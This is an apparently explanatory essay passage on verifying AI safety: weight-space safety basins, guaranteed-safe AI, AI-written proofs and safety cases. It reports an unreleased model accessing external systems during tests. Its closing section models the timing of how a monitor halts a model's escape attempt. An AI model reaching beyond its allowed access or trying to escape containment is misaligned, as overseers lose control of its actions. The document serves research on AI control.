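Researchers have measured safety around the weights of much larger models by sampling. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) took four open language models trained to refuse harmful requests, moved their weights in random directions, and recorded how often attacks succeeded. Around each model they found a "safety basin", a neighbourhood in which the model stayed about as safe as before. Larger models had wider basins. Models outside the basin lost their safety but still wrote fluent text.

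Peng and colleagues call the basin surprising because fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can easily remove a model's safety. *AsFT* (2025), which is meant to keep fine-tuning inside the basin, defines it formally. In this definition, α and β are the distances moved along two random directions in the space of weights, and the basin is the set of pairs (α, β), within stated limits, for which the attack success rate stays below a threshold. This set resembles a safe region, but it has only two dimensions, while the space of weights has billions.

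A random step in n dimensions moves only about 1/√n of its length along any particular direction. For a model with 7 billion weights, √n is about 84,000. Suppose the model becomes unsafe once its weights move 1 unit in one specific direction. A random step of length 1,000 moves them about 0.012 units that way, so thousands of random samples would suggest a wide basin even though an unsafe model lies 1 unit from the centre. Fine-tuning follows the gradient rather than moving at random, and if the training examples show the model complying with harmful requests, the gradient leads towards compliance.

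More samples would not solve this problem. They would improve the estimate of the unsafe share of the neighbourhood, but engineers and attackers do not choose updates from it at random. Each sample is also judged on a finite list of harmful requests. By contrast, a certified weight region covers every direction, including the worst. Sampling is more informative about disturbances that resemble random noise, as rounding errors often do.

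### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes instead to prove a quantitative guarantee about an AI system's effects on its environment, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its environment, a safety specification defines which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model. In the braking example, the equations of motion are the world model, stopping before the obstacle is the specification, and the algebra serves as the verifier.

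Checking a language model's proposed actions for physical harm could avoid both obstacles to verifying it. The specification can refer to physical events, such as a collision or the release of a toxin, which are easier to define than harmful text. The verifier also may not need to analyse the network if it can check each proposed action before it is carried out, much as a control envelope is used to check a vehicle's actions.

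The guarantee then depends on the world model, and critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough one. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the initial state of the world, which would be very hard to collect. Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thinks some proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He favours formally verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

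Dalrymple and colleagues write that the world model need not be complete, that its detail should depend on the specification and the context of use, and that it should overestimate the relevant effects where possible. Other proponents accept most of the specific objections but see the slow adoption of formal methods in the past as a poor guide to the future, because they expect that within a decade adversaries will be much more powerful and AI systems will be much better at mathematics.

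Overestimating works well for the car, because almost all of the danger depends on a few quantities that engineers can bound. If they assume the lowest braking rate for a wet road, they don't need to model the rain itself. Overestimating works badly for a general assistant, because a cautious model of its users has to include someone who would misuse any helpful fact, which makes most answers about chemistry, medicine or computer security unsafe. The proponents' reply is therefore convincing for machines with a narrow task, but much less convincing for a chatbot.

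In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its director.

### What cheaper proofs change

In 2026, AI systems wrote computer-checked proofs of mathematical statements that had been open for decades. They also write verification software. Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It came second in the competition and settled 3,108 tasks in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, without a recorded error. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to proofs about seL4, the core of an operating system.

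A proof that passes a proof checker can be trusted whether a person or a language model wrote it. Network verifiers do not offer this assurance yet, because the competition lets them report that a property holds without giving a proof that another program can check. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a longer-term goal. AI-written verifiers make this goal more urgent, since their code may contain errors that no person has looked for.

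Proofs that are easy to produce can secure the calculation behind a certificate, but they don't make the other things it depends on more reliable. An AI system can propose a specification or a world model, but a proof checker cannot verify that either one is right. Such proofs could still help indirectly, because an engineer who can prove a property under fifty different sets of assumptions can see which assumptions matter and spend the measurement budget on those.

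At any temperature above zero, a language model gives every possible next word some probability unless a filter removes it. Without a filter, the claim that the model never writes a forbidden text is therefore false, so no prover can establish it. A prover could at most establish a bound on the probability that the model writes such a text.

### Safety cases

AI companies rely on other kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, described the company's older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing its most serious risks. By August, the company was rewriting its rules. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal tests. OpenAI tightened its controls on network access and paused its largest planned reinforcement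 learning run.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes OpenAI's use of safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

A safety case can combine test results, monitoring records and expert judgement, none of which fits into a formal proof. It can also include an argument that the tests resemble real use, which a proof has to assume. But no program can check the whole argument, so reviewers have to notice if it leaves out a hazard. A developer who writes the case also has an interest in its approval.

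A safety case can include proofs, and these are easier to obtain for the containment of a model than for its text. "This job opens no connection except to the listed addresses" is a precise statement about ordinary software. Time limits are suitable too. OpenAI reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Suppose a monitor needs d seconds to detect an escape attempt and order the halt, and the attempt needs at least h seconds to succeed. Containment then requires

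d + 35 < h,

which has the same form as the watchdog's condition b + c < D. If h is 60, the monitor has less than 25 seconds. The proof takes one line, but the value of h has to come from tests, and a more capable model may need less than 60 seconds.
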